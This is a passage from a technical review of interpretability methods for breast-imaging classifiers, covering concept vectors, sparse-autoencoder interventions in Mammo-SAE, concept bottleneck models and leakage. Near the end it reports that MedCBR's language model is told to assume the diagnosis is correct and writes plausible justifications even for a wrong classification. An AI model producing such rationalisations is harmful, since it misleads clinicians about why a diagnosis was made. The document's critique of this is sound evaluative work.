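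Linear models trained to predict the concepts from a network's features were scored by normalised average precision, which is higher when images with a concept are ranked above the others and corrects for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the everyday concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For a dataset of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, using toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

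The comparison somewhat favours the scene classifier, which learned all its features for recognising scenes, while the concept models used features learned for something else. Even so, a concept that a network can barely detect is unlikely to be the reason for an accurate prediction. In the melanoma experiment, this applies more to the clinical concepts than to the shortcuts.

People also have trouble recognising concepts in images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online and gave each person ten photographs, along with either a concept-based explanation or a set of ten example images for each of four scenes. Participants given concepts marked the ones they could see, and the researchers used these marks to calculate a score for each scene. They then checked whether the highest-scoring scene matched the network's prediction.

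| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Agreement with the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would give 25%, so all the explanations helped, but concepts were hardly better than examples and took longer. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82% of the participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32. This limit is based mainly on preference, since no group worked with more than 32. The participants were laypeople looking at everyday scenes, and radiologists might manage a longer list of terms they use daily. Still, the 298 concepts that Mammo-CLIP Dissect counted as learned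 are more than nine times the recommended limit.

### The reversed result in Mammo-CLIP Dissect

Salahuddin and colleagues found in their main experiment that a network trained on mammograms aligned better with the concepts than one trained on photographs. In the appendix, they repeat the comparison with other dissectors and probe images.

| Comparison | Dissector | Probe images | Network with the higher mean score and more concepts |
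|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | each network's own | mammograms | mammography network |
| Setups A and B | general CLIP for both | photographs | photograph network |
| Setups C and D | each network's own | mammograms and photographs | mammography network |

For setups A and B, the researchers used 5,000 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The photograph network had the higher mean scores and led in both everyday and mammography-related concepts. None of the 5,000 images was a mammogram, so the mammography-related labels can't have described findings in them. The number of such labels is therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned about mammograms, and this comparison doesn't show that the network trained on mammograms learned less about them.

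Salahuddin and colleagues attribute the shift toward everyday concepts to the general dissector and take it as a sign of how important training on mammograms is. They may be right, but they changed the dissector and the probe images at the same time. General CLIP may favour the photograph network whatever the images are, or photographs may favour that network with any dissector because it was trained on such images. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly true.

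In setups C and D, the researchers kept the dissectors of the main experiment and changed only the probe images, adding photographs to the mammograms. (A figure caption mentions only photographs, but the text and the table of setups both describe a mixture.) The mammography network led again, so adding photographs wasn't enough to reverse the result. The mixture still contained mammograms, so this doesn't show that the dissector caused the reversal in A and B.

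A mixed probe dataset may even make it easier for neurons to get mammographic labels. A neuron that responds to any grey X-ray image will have mammograms as its top images, and a dissector trained on mammography reports is likely to match them with a radiological term. The photograph network was still paired with its own dissector, whose image and text encoders had never been trained together. In setup C, the photograph network didn't pass the threshold in any concept category, but the threshold was the mammography network's mean score, which was higher than the photograph network's.

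Two more comparisons would separate the effect of the dissector from that of the probe dataset. One would use general CLIP to name both networks' neurons on mammograms, and the other would use Mammo-CLIP to name them on photographs. If the photograph network did better with general CLIP and worse with Mammo-CLIP, whichever images were used, the dissector would be responsible. If which network did better depended on the images, the probe dataset would be responsible.

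### Making explanations more stable

Some of the instability comes from choosing control images at random and is easy to reduce. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of control images, so using ten times as many reduces the variance to about a tenth. The paper's experiments with images, tables, text and combinations of images and text agreed with this.

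The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, stayed about the same as N grew in most of their settings. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to images whose sensitivity S(x) is close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign. Suppose 30 of 100 malignant images have a clearly positive sensitivity, 30 a clearly negative one, and 40 a sensitivity near zero. If those 40 all flip together, the TCAV score can be 0.3 in one run and 0.7 in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. A researcher with 2,000 control images would therefore get a more stable score from, say, 20 runs of 100 images each than from a single run with all 2,000.

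Averaging makes a result repeatable, but it can't correct a biased choice of images. In the worked example, a thousand runs on the dataset where calcifications always come with dense tissue would give a TCAV score of 1 every time. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend difference of means, the method used in that example, for a stable vector. It is fast, but it picks up every average difference between the two groups of images, including density. They also mention a method by Pahde and colleagues (2025), which reduces noise by finding the direction that best tracks how strongly a concept is present. That direction would still follow density wherever density and the concept rise together.

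Concept vectors can also be made from text, without labelled images of the concept. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a doctoral thesis, uses such vectors to look for faults in a chest X-ray classifier. The method, TextCAVs, passes a phrase through a CLIP model and maps the result to the classifier's activations. Nobody has to collect examples of architectural distortion, for instance, but the vector then depends on how well the CLIP model represents the phrase, and on the images and text used to fit the mapping. Mammo-CLIP would be an obvious choice for mammography, but it matches phrases with mammograms rather poorly.

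Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but they also warn that an explanation is valid only for images like those in the probe dataset. A hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in the training data can't use one probe dataset to follow this advice and get an explanation that is valid for its own images. It could produce one explanation with images like the training data and another with its own, and distrust any concept whose influence changes. An unchanged influence would be weaker evidence that a concept can be trusted, since calcifications and dense tissue may occur together in both datasets. To account for this, the hospital would have to choose control images with the same mix of density grades, views and scanners as the images that show the concept.

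## Testing whether a prediction uses a concept: Mammo-SAE

Well-chosen probe images make it clearer which concepts a network's neurons respond to. But a network can contain a neuron that responds to calcifications and not use it to calculate a cancer score. The network uses a concept only if its score depends on the activations that track that concept.

A hypothetical classifier shows the difference. Its output layer multiplies each of three neurons' activations by a weight and adds the results. Neurons A and B respond to calcifications, and neuron C responds to the background around the breast.

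| Neuron | Activation, image with calcifications | Activation, image without | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The first image scores 2.2 and the second 1.2. Neuron A separates the two images best, so a method that names neurons would probably label it "calcification", but its weight is 0, so it contributes nothing to the scores. A researcher can find this out by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recalculating the scores. Without A, the scores don't change. Without B, both images score 1.0 and the classifier can't tell them apart. Without C, both scores fall by 1.0, so their order and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 1.5 no longer flags the first image.

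An intervention means changing an activation and recalculating the output. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) reports interventions on Mammo-CLIP's image encoder. The classifiers in these experiments score images for "mass" and "suspicious calcification", not for cancer, so the results concern how a network detects findings.

### Training the sparse autoencoder

Nakka switched off features from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network meant to recover the features that the original network represents. Nakka used these instead of the original network's neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, with each feature represented as a direction across many neurons.

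The last layer of Mammo-CLIP's image encoder describes each patch of the mammogram with 2,048 activations. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns them into 16,384 feature activations. Its second half, the decoder, uses these to rebuild the original 2,048 numbers. Training minimises

L = ‖W_dec φ(W_enc x) − x‖² + λ‖φ(W_enc x)‖₁

Here x is the patch's original activations, W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder weights, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the sum of the squared differences between the rebuilt and original activations. The second, the sparsity loss, is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Nakka set λ to 0.00003. The sparsity loss penalizes feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to describe each patch with only a few active features.

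Neither loss term uses radiologists' labels, so a feature may not match a radiological concept. The sparsity loss can also merge two concepts. Suppose a patch has two activations, 3 from calcifications and 4 from dense tissue, and every feature is a direction of length 1. Rebuilding the patch with two separate features takes activations of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single combined feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) takes an activation of only 5. If calcifications and dense tissue nearly always occur together in the training patches, the autoencoder may therefore learn the combined feature, and switching it off would remove both concepts.

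Nakka checked that the classifiers still worked with the rebuilt activations. For masses, the AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.763 with the pretrained encoder, which had learned only from images and reports, and from 0.856 to 0.855 with the encoder fine-tuned to detect masses. Nakka reports that every loss was below 2%, but the pretrained encoder's loss for masses was 2.3 percentage points. For suspicious calcifications, the AUC with rebuilt activations was 0.933 for the pretrained encoder and 0.979 for the fine-tuned one.

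All these tests used one autoencoder, which Nakka trained on the fine-tuned calcification classifier. Sharing it across networks saves computing time and gives them a common set of features, but those features suit the calcification classifier best.

### Matching features with marked regions

To find the features for a concept, Nakka averaged each feature's activation over all patches of all training images that showed the concept, then ranked the features by this average. Nakka made a second ranking in the same way from images without the concept.

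Ranking by average activation favours features that are active over large areas. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, and a calcification feature has an activation of 20 in two of them and zero elsewhere. Its average is 0.04. A background feature with an activation of 0.5 in 400 patches averages 0.2 and ranks higher, even if it is just as active in images without calcifications. Ranking by the difference between a feature's average in images with calcifications and its average in images without them would have avoided this.

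Nakka then compared the ten highest-ranked features with the boxes that radiologists had drawn in VinDr-Mammo. For each feature, the software kept roughly the most active 5% of the map and drew rectangles around those areas. A rectangle counted as a hit if its overlap with a radiologist's box was at least 25% of the total area the two covered. Mean average precision combines the share of rectangles that were hits with the share of boxes they found, and runs from 0 to 1. The averages in the last column are calculated from the ten published values.

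| Finding | Encoder | Best of the ten features | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | Pretrained | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Suspicious calcification | Fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.107 |
| Mass | Pretrained | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Mass | Fine-tuned | 0.316 | 0.168 |

Even the best features overlapped poorly with the marked regions. Three of the ten mass features in the fine-tuned encoder scored zero, and three of the ten calcification features scored below 0.01. The measure may explain some of the poor overlap, because a rectangle around 5% of the map can be far larger than a small group of calcifications and fall below the 25% threshold even when it is centred on them.

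From the example images, Nakka reports that seven of the ten calcification features were strongly active inside the marked region and that the mass features aligned weakly. Over the whole dataset, however, the mass features had higher scores than the calcification features.

Nakka also writes that the fine-tuned encoder scored consistently higher than the pretrained one. It scored higher at seven of the ten ranks for each finding, and its average was three to six times as high. The shared autoencoder may explain part of the gap, since its features came from a fine-tuned network and may describe the pretrained one poorly. Nakka takes the pretrained encoder's low scores as a sign that it often relies on irrelevant background, but overlap alone can't show what a network relies on.

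Fine-tuning also widened the difference between the average activations for images with and without a finding, and feature 13867 became the dominant one for suspicious calcifications. In the paper's own abstract, Nakka credits this sharper separation with improving both interpretability and performance. The online summary of the August 2025 revision mentions only an analysis of which features the model relies on during fine-tuning. Separation and AUC rose together, but no experiment tested whether one caused the other.

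### Switching features off

Nakka ran two kinds of intervention. The first kept only the top-ranked features for images with the finding and for images without it, and set all others to zero. Keeping the top ten from each ranking, at most 20 of 16,384 features, nearly restored the original AUC in several tests. The second set the top-ranked features to zero and kept the rest. Removing more than the top ten sharply reduced the AUC.

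These results show that the classifiers' performance depends on a small group of features. They don't show which of these features matter, or that the group matters because it represents calcifications or masses. The group contains the most active features, including background ones, so removing it also removes a large part of the signal. A useful control would be to remove ten very active features that barely differ between images with and without the finding. If the AUC stayed about the same, the drop in Nakka's test would be easier to attribute to the finding.

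Single features would be easy to test in this layer. An EfficientNet normally averages its last activations over all patches and passes the result to one output layer. If Nakka's classifiers do the same, a feature's contribution to the score, before its conversion to a probability, is

contribution = average activation × (w · d)

where w is the list of output weights and d is the feature's direction in the decoder. A feature with w · d = 0 is like neuron A in the invented classifier, present but unused. Nakka could have listed this number for every feature, next to its overlap with the radiologists' boxes.

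### The background feature

Nakka describes feature 15699 in more detail than any other confounding factor. It responds to a background region and was active in both encoders, whether or not the image showed suspicious calcifications. It appears to be the second-ranked calcification feature in the fine-tuned encoder, with an overlap score of 0.007. Nakka considers it evidence that the classifier partly relies on confounding features even after fine-tuning.

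Supporting that conclusion would require switching off feature 15699 alone, a test the paper doesn't report. The feature's steady activity could also be harmless. If it adds the same amount to every score, like neuron C, it can't help the classifier separate images, and removing it would leave the AUC unchanged. It becomes a problem if its activity varies with something other than disease, such as the scanner or the position of the breast, and the score varies with that activity.

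A hospital could investigate such a finding on its own stored examinations. With access to the network's activations, it could compare the feature's average activity across scanners and views, then switch the feature off and count how many examinations cross the threshold in use as a result. If the product returns only a score, as many commercial products do, the hospital could black out the area outside the breast, provided the feature is active there, and run the images again. If 40 of 1,000 examinations changed between flagged and unflagged, the hospital would have a concrete fault to report to the vendor.

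Switching a feature off permanently, which Nakka suggests as a future use, would create a different classifier. The hospital would need to measure sensitivity and specificity again, because the feature might also carry useful information or keep the scores in the range the threshold was set for.

### From dependence to accuracy

An intervention shows that, in the images tested, the classifier's output depends on a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature represents calcifications. An overlap score of 0.28 leaves considerable doubt about that. If a feature responds to both calcifications and skin markers, switching it off changes the output, but the classifier might be relying on the markers.

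A classifier can also depend on the right concept and still be inaccurate. If it flagged every mammogram with calcifications, an intervention would correctly show that it used them, even at a hospital where most calcifications are benign. The AUCs in *Mammo-SAE* don't show how accurately the classifiers detect cancer either, because VinDr-Mammo has no biopsy results.

A few interventions also can't rule out other shortcuts. Nakka looked at the heatmaps of only the ten top-ranked features per class. A feature that responds to a rare skin marker would have a low average activation, so it wouldn't reach the top ten, but it could determine the score in the few images that show the marker.

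*Mammo-SAE* is a workshop paper by a single author. It covers two findings and the last layer of one model family, and no radiologist read mammograms with its output. Nakka lists nipple retraction and skin thickening among the findings still to be tested, but VinDr-Mammo has few examples of either. Ghosh and colleagues report in *Mammo-FM* that, of the 5,000 patients in VinDr-Mammo, 22 have nipple retraction and 34 have skin thickening.

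*Mammo-FM* applies the method to a predicted risk of breast cancer. Ghosh and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on about 1.2 million patches and ranked its features by their effect on that risk. They switched features on one after another in random order and recorded how much the predicted risk changed as each was added. Averaging a feature's changes over 100 random orders estimates its Shapley value, which is its share of the prediction. Unlike Nakka's group tests, this gives a separate value for each feature.

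To describe an important feature in words, the researchers switched it off and found the sentence in the patient's report whose match with the image fell most. In one high-risk case, the top feature was active over a mass in the left breast, and the sentence mentioned a mass there. This example is encouraging, but some sentence will always show the largest fall, even if none describes the feature. The paper presents selected cases and doesn't report how often the sentence is right. The risk model had also learned to imitate the scores of MIRAI, an existing risk model, so a feature may rank highly because it helps reproduce MIRAI's mistakes.

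### Other medical images and tests of reliability

Studies of other medical images have mostly tested whether concepts are present. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a chest X-ray model and correlated its features with labelled findings. A second model, MedGemma, named the features from example images, then picked out matching images using only the names. It reached about 70% accuracy or more for 21 distinct feature descriptions, compared with two for the original model's neurons. Renzulli and colleagues didn't test whether changing a feature changed a diagnosis, and they say that medical experts still need to check the names.

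Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 CT and MRI images, mainly of normal anatomy. With only ten features, they kept 87.8% of one model's AUC of 0.907 for recognising anatomy. Guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, would keep 55%, so the ten features kept about 73% of the model's performance above chance.

A useful test for judging *Mammo-SAE* is a control that uses a network with random parameters. Some autoencoders reconstructed this network's activations well, explaining up to 91.5% of their variance, but the AUC never rose above 0.651. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features mean anything.

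Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more serious doubt from experiments on language models. They trained autoencoders with some weights held at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), and just as well for making targeted changes to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). So a successful intervention can show that the output depends on a direction without showing that the autoencoder has found one of the network's own features.

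The features can also change when a researcher repeats the training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of a large autoencoder for a language model, and just 30% of the features recurred. The type of autoencoder Nakka used, with a ReLU function and a penalty on the sum of activations, was more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that recurring features carry most of the information relevant to predictions, while each unstable feature has little effect.

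The features that matter most to Nakka's classifiers may therefore be among the more reproducible, but Nakka trained only one autoencoder. Training several more with different starting weights would show whether features like 13867 and 15699 reappear and whether switching them off has the same effect.

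## Classifiers that predict radiological features before malignancy

Nakka had to search a trained network for features that respond to calcifications and then test whether the score depended on them. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the image and computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone, so the search is unnecessary. Researchers can compare each prediction with a radiologist's label, and a radiologist who disagrees with a prediction can change it and recalculate the diagnosis.

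### IAIA-BL and the margins of masses

IAIA-BL, the classifier of breast masses that lost accuracy at Emory, applies this idea to a single property, the margin. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, started with 1,136 digital screening images of masses from 484 patients at Duke. One radiologist labelled the margins, and pathology supplied the diagnoses. The researchers left out 579 masses with obscured margins, which are a poor guide to malignancy, and 41 with microlobulated margins, because there were too few. They used 78 of the remaining 516 images for testing. Because of these exclusions, the model labels every mass with one of the three other margin types, even when the margin is obscured, the most common type in the original data. Kim, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models*, have since extended the design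 to all five margin types.

IAIA-BL works in five steps.

1. A convolutional network divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and describes each cell with 512 numbers.
2. The model compares every cell with 11 prototypes, which are patches of training images: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. The similarity is log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)], where d is the squared distance between the two descriptions and ε is a small constant, so it grows as the distance shrinks.
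3. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest of the 196 similarities.
4. It combines these averages into a score for each margin type: c (circumscribed), i (indistinct) and s (spiculated).
5. It computes m = −16c − 10i + 6s, and turns m into a probability of malignancy, 1/(1 + e^(−(m − 155)/100)).

An early version of the network had high validation accuracy but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. Barnett and colleagues then had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin in 30 images, and penalised the network for responding elsewhere. In the final model, 94% of the most active pixels lay in the lesion area, but only 41% lay on the part of the margin the radiologist had marked.

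The model identified the margin correctly in 83% of the test images. Its agreement with the radiologist, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 between radiologists in earlier studies. This comparison favours the model, because the same radiologist labelled its training and test images, so it had to match only one person's judgments. For malignancy, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.87 of VGG-16, an ordinary network that predicted the diagnosis directly from the image. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer reached 0.91. They had more information than the model but used consumer-grade monitors.

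The weight of −10 for indistinct margins can mislead a reader who looks at it alone, because each prototype affects all three margin scores. Alone, it seems to conflict with studies cited in *Development and internal validation of an interpretable mammography-based model*, which found higher malignancy rates for indistinct margins, and with a figure caption by Moffett and colleagues, which states that such margins moderately raise IAIA-BL's malignancy score. Before the final adjustment of the weights, each prototype adds to its own margin's score with a weight of 1 and to the other two with a weight of −1. One more unit of similarity to an indistinct prototype then changes m by −10 + 16 − 6 = 0. For a spiculated prototype the change is 6 + 16 + 10 = 32, and for a circumscribed one it is −16 + 10 − 6 = −12. An indistinct margin is therefore neutral at these starting weights, though training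 may have moved it either way.

### A wrong margin and two ways to correct it

Suppose a mass has a spiculated margin, but IAIA-BL classifies it as circumscribed. The margin scores below are invented, and the probabilities follow from the published formula.

| | Circumscribed | Indistinct | Spiculated | Probability of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 12 | −6 | −14 | 0.02 |
| Reader swaps two scores | −14 | −6 | 12 | 0.88 |
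| Reader raises "spiculated" just above "circumscribed" | 12 | −6 | 13 | 0.11 |

In the first row, m = −16 × 12 − 10 × (−6) + 6 × (−14) = −216. Subtracting 155 and dividing by 100 gives −3.71, which corresponds to a probability of 0.02. This is below Moffett and colleagues' threshold of 0.03, so the model would not flag the mass.

A radiologist who sees lines radiating from the mass could swap the circumscribed and spiculated scores, which raises the probability to 0.88. Raising the spiculated score to 13 also changes the model's answer to "spiculated", but the probability is then only 0.11. Both corrections put the mass above the threshold, and both would lead to a biopsy if radiologists took the probabilities at face value, since they recommend one for any risk above 2%. Still, software that lets radiologists change the name of a margin has to convert that name into scores, and the designers'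 choice of scores affects the probability.

### A BI-RADS bottleneck for ultrasound

In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice matters. Their results can't show how well a bottleneck would work on screening mammograms, because ultrasound makes images with sound waves, the operator chooses the views, and doctors often use it to examine an area that has already raised concern.

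Bunnell and colleagues used 8,854 images from 994 women in a registry for Hawaii and the Pacific Islands, 249 of whom had breast cancer. One radiologist, who didn't know which women had cancer, outlined the lesions and described them in BI-RADS terms. The model finds a lesion, predicts five BI-RADS properties and computes the probability of cancer from them. The researchers reduced each property to two values, one suggesting a benign lesion and the other cancer. A margin is either circumscribed or not, so spiculated and indistinct margins count as the same finding. Any change in the image behind the lesion counts as suspicious, including the bright band typical of harmless cysts.

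| Property | Model's AUC | Agreement between two radiologists (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo pattern | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Margin | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Shape | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Orientation | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Posterior features | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The model did worst on the two properties that the radiologists agreed on least, so some of its errors may come from inconsistent labels. More training images labeled by the same reader would not necessarily fix those errors.

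Bunnell and colleagues tried three versions of the final stage. The first was a weighted sum of the concepts, the second could combine them in nonlinear ways, and the third was nonlinear and also had a side channel, an extra number not tied to any named concept. They then corrected wrong concept predictions on the test images by setting the score for the correct value either just past halfway (0.51) or close to the maximum (0.99).

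| Final stage | Cancer AUC, no correction | Corrected to 0.51 | Corrected to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear with side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

(The abstract gives 0.876 as the AUC before correction, but in the results that figure belongs to a comparison model without concepts.)

Giving the model the right answers with near certainty made every version worse. Bunnell and colleagues suspect this happened because the final stage had learned from the network's own graded scores. This is plausible, because if the final stage receives each concept as log-odds, a correction to 0.51 becomes 0.04 and a correction to 0.99 becomes 4.6. The stronger correction then has 115 times the effect of the weaker one, and more than five times the effect of a concept that the network had correctly scored at 0.7. The concepts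 the network got wrong would therefore dominate the diagnosis.

Small corrections did not improve the version with the side channel, and the researchers infer that its predictions relied on the unnamed number instead of the concepts. But the stronger corrections lowered its AUC, so its predictions must have depended partly on the concepts.

The improvement to 0.885 is also close to a best case. The software changed only concepts known to be wrong, and the corrections came from the radiologist whose labels had trained the model. A different reader would sometimes change a concept that was right.

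### Leakage

A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, true answers to these two questions allow at most 60% accuracy, because they identify only the 3s and 4s and the model has to guess for the other eight digits. But a 9 might score 0.10 on "is a 4" because it looks a little like one, while a 2 might score 0.01. The model's final stage can learn that 0.10 usually means an odd digit, although neither image shows a 4.

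The same could happen with a spiculated margin. If the score for "spiculated" is slightly higher in fatty breasts, and fatty breasts are more common among older women, the score also carries some information about age, which helps to predict cancer. A radiologist who sees a score of 0.8 can't tell how much of it comes from the margin. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that we can then no longer read the score as the probability that the concept is present.

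*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) suggests that leakage can be considerable in mammography. Ma and Gilhuijs trained bottleneck models on crops of masses and calcifications from CBIS-DDSM. They compared a standard model with one that also used prior knowledge of how often each concept occurs in benign and malignant lesions. The figures below are averages over runs with concept labels for 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of patients.

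| Lesions | Model | Concept AUC | Diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Standard | 0.585 | 0.819 |
| Masses | With prior knowledge | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Calcifications | Standard | 0.615 | 0.763 |
| Calcifications | With prior knowledge | 0.757 | 0.758 |

The standard mass model could barely recognise the concepts, yet it diagnosed masses almost as well as the version that recognised them much better. For calcifications, the version that recognised concepts better had a slightly lower diagnostic AUC. The models probably based their diagnoses largely on information other than the named findings. The runs without any concept labels contribute to this, because nothing in the standard model's training then connects an output with its name. Ma and Gilhuijs present the steady diagnostic performance as a strength and don't discuss leakage.

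The better concept scores may contain leakage too. For patients without labels, training compares only the average predictions with the known frequencies. If 70% of malignant masses were spiculated, a model could match that frequency by giving every malignant-looking mass a spiculated score of 0.7, whatever its margin. Because spiculated masses are more often malignant, this score would separate them from other masses better than chance, even though it measured only how malignant a mass looked. Calculating the concept AUC separately for malignant and benign masses would reveal this.

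Ma and Gilhuijs also tested Mammo-CLIP, the dissector in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, on the same concepts using only phrases. Its AUC was only around 0.50.

### Attempts to reduce leakage

The most direct way to reduce leakage is to pass along yes-or-no answers instead of graded scores, as in the "hard" bottleneck models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). A 9 and a 2 then both count as "not a 4". According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, this reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Errors can also carry information. For example, if a model wrongly answers "obscured" mainly in dense breasts, that answer reveals something about density. Yes-or-no answers also discard the difference between a doubtful margin and an obvious one, which a radiologist might want to know.

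Barnett and colleagues trained IAIA-BL in stages, fitting its malignancy weights only after the margin stage was finished, so the malignancy labels couldn't shape the margin scores. But Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in models trained in stages, because graded scores preserve some of the image's structure even without being trained to. IAIA-BL passes on unrestricted margin scores, so its design doesn't rule out leakage.

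Some designs make leakage worse. Concept embedding models describe each concept with several numbers to gain accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that this extra capacity tends to amplify leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that a side channel like the one in the ultrasound model lets information bypass the concepts directly.

One measure of leakage, concept-task leakage, is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the diagnosis than the concept's true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark paper, reports a leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, with one training run each. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model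 predicts the diagnosis from its concepts.

A concept score can also come from the wrong part of the image. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses rough outlines of the lesions during training to discourage this, much as Barnett and colleagues used marked margins. Outlines can reduce the influence of surrounding tissue on the score, but they can't prevent the brightness of a mass from influencing the score for its margin, because both are in the same place.

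### Correct findings and a wrong diagnosis

A model without leakage can still misdiagnose a lesion after predicting every concept correctly. Ma and Gilhuijs corrected every wrong concept prediction in their models with prior knowledge, which were trained with concept labels for 10% of patients. This raised the diagnostic AUC from 0.825 to 0.836 for masses and from 0.767 to 0.801 for calcifications. An AUC of 0.836 means that the model still scores the benign mass higher in about one in six pairs of a benign and a malignant mass.

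The same correction raised the AUC for nodules in lung scans from 0.764 to 0.903. The difference may come from the malignancy labels. For the lung scans, these were the radiologists' own ratings of how malignant each nodule looked, which they presumably based on the features they described. The CBIS-DDSM labels are confirmed diagnoses, which don't depend on how the lesion looked.

Benign and malignant lesions can share the same description, which is why BI-RADS category 4 covers risks from 2% to 95%. The concept list may also leave out something important. IAIA-BL uses only the margin, and Barnett and colleagues expect that adding the patient's age could improve its predictions. In the ultrasound model, an accurate description of a cyst with a bright band behind it can still count toward cancer. The weights in the final stage are learned from the training patients, so they may not suit a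 hospital where indistinct margins are more often benign.

A written explanation can hide such an error. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents MedCBR, which predicts both concepts and malignancy from the same image features, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on the predicted concepts. A language model then writes an explanation from these predictions and a summary of the BI-RADS rules. Its instructions, printed in the paper's supplement, tell it to assume that the diagnosis is correct.

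In one mammography example, MedCBR detected a regular shape, an obscured margin and moderate density in a benign mass, and classified it as malignant. The language model wrote that a regular shape favours a benign lesion and that an obscured margin alone doesn't justify a diagnosis of cancer, but that the margin and density together raised suspicion. In another example, MedCBR correctly classified a lesion with clustered fine pleomorphic calcifications as benign, and the language model wrote that other factors might have outweighed these suspicious signs. Given its instructions, the language model would probably have justified the opposite diagnosis in both cases.

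### The cost in accuracy

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes a fundamental trade-off between predictive performance and transparency. The comparisons on breast images show a smaller and less consistent loss of performance than this description suggests.

| Images | AUC, diagnosis through concepts | AUC, diagnosis straight from the image |
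|---|---|---|
| Duke masses (Moffett and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Emory masses (Moffett and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Ultrasound (Bunnell and colleagues) | 0.863 | 0.850 |
| Ultrasound (Harmanani and colleagues) | 0.918 | 0.935 |
| CBIS-DDSM (Harmanani and colleagues) | 0.818 | 0.824 |

The Duke figure for the unrestricted network is slightly higher than in the 2021 paper because Moffett and colleagues fixed a bug and retrained VGG-16. Most of the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. Bunnell and colleagues' ultrasound result even reverses (0.861 against 0.876) when the model's outline of a lesion must match the radiologist's more closely to count.

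AUCs can understate how many false alarms a model raises at a particular threshold, though. Moffett and colleagues chose a threshold for each model by the same rule. At Duke and Emory together, IAIA-BL then caught 56 cancers and VGG-16 caught 55, but IAIA-BL flagged 83 of the 118 benign images and VGG-16 flagged 50. A different rule might have narrowed this gap. In the iCAD images, IAIA-BL caught 398 of 447 cancers and VGG-16 caught 312, but only two masses were benign, too few to estimate how many more false alarms would come with the extra detections.

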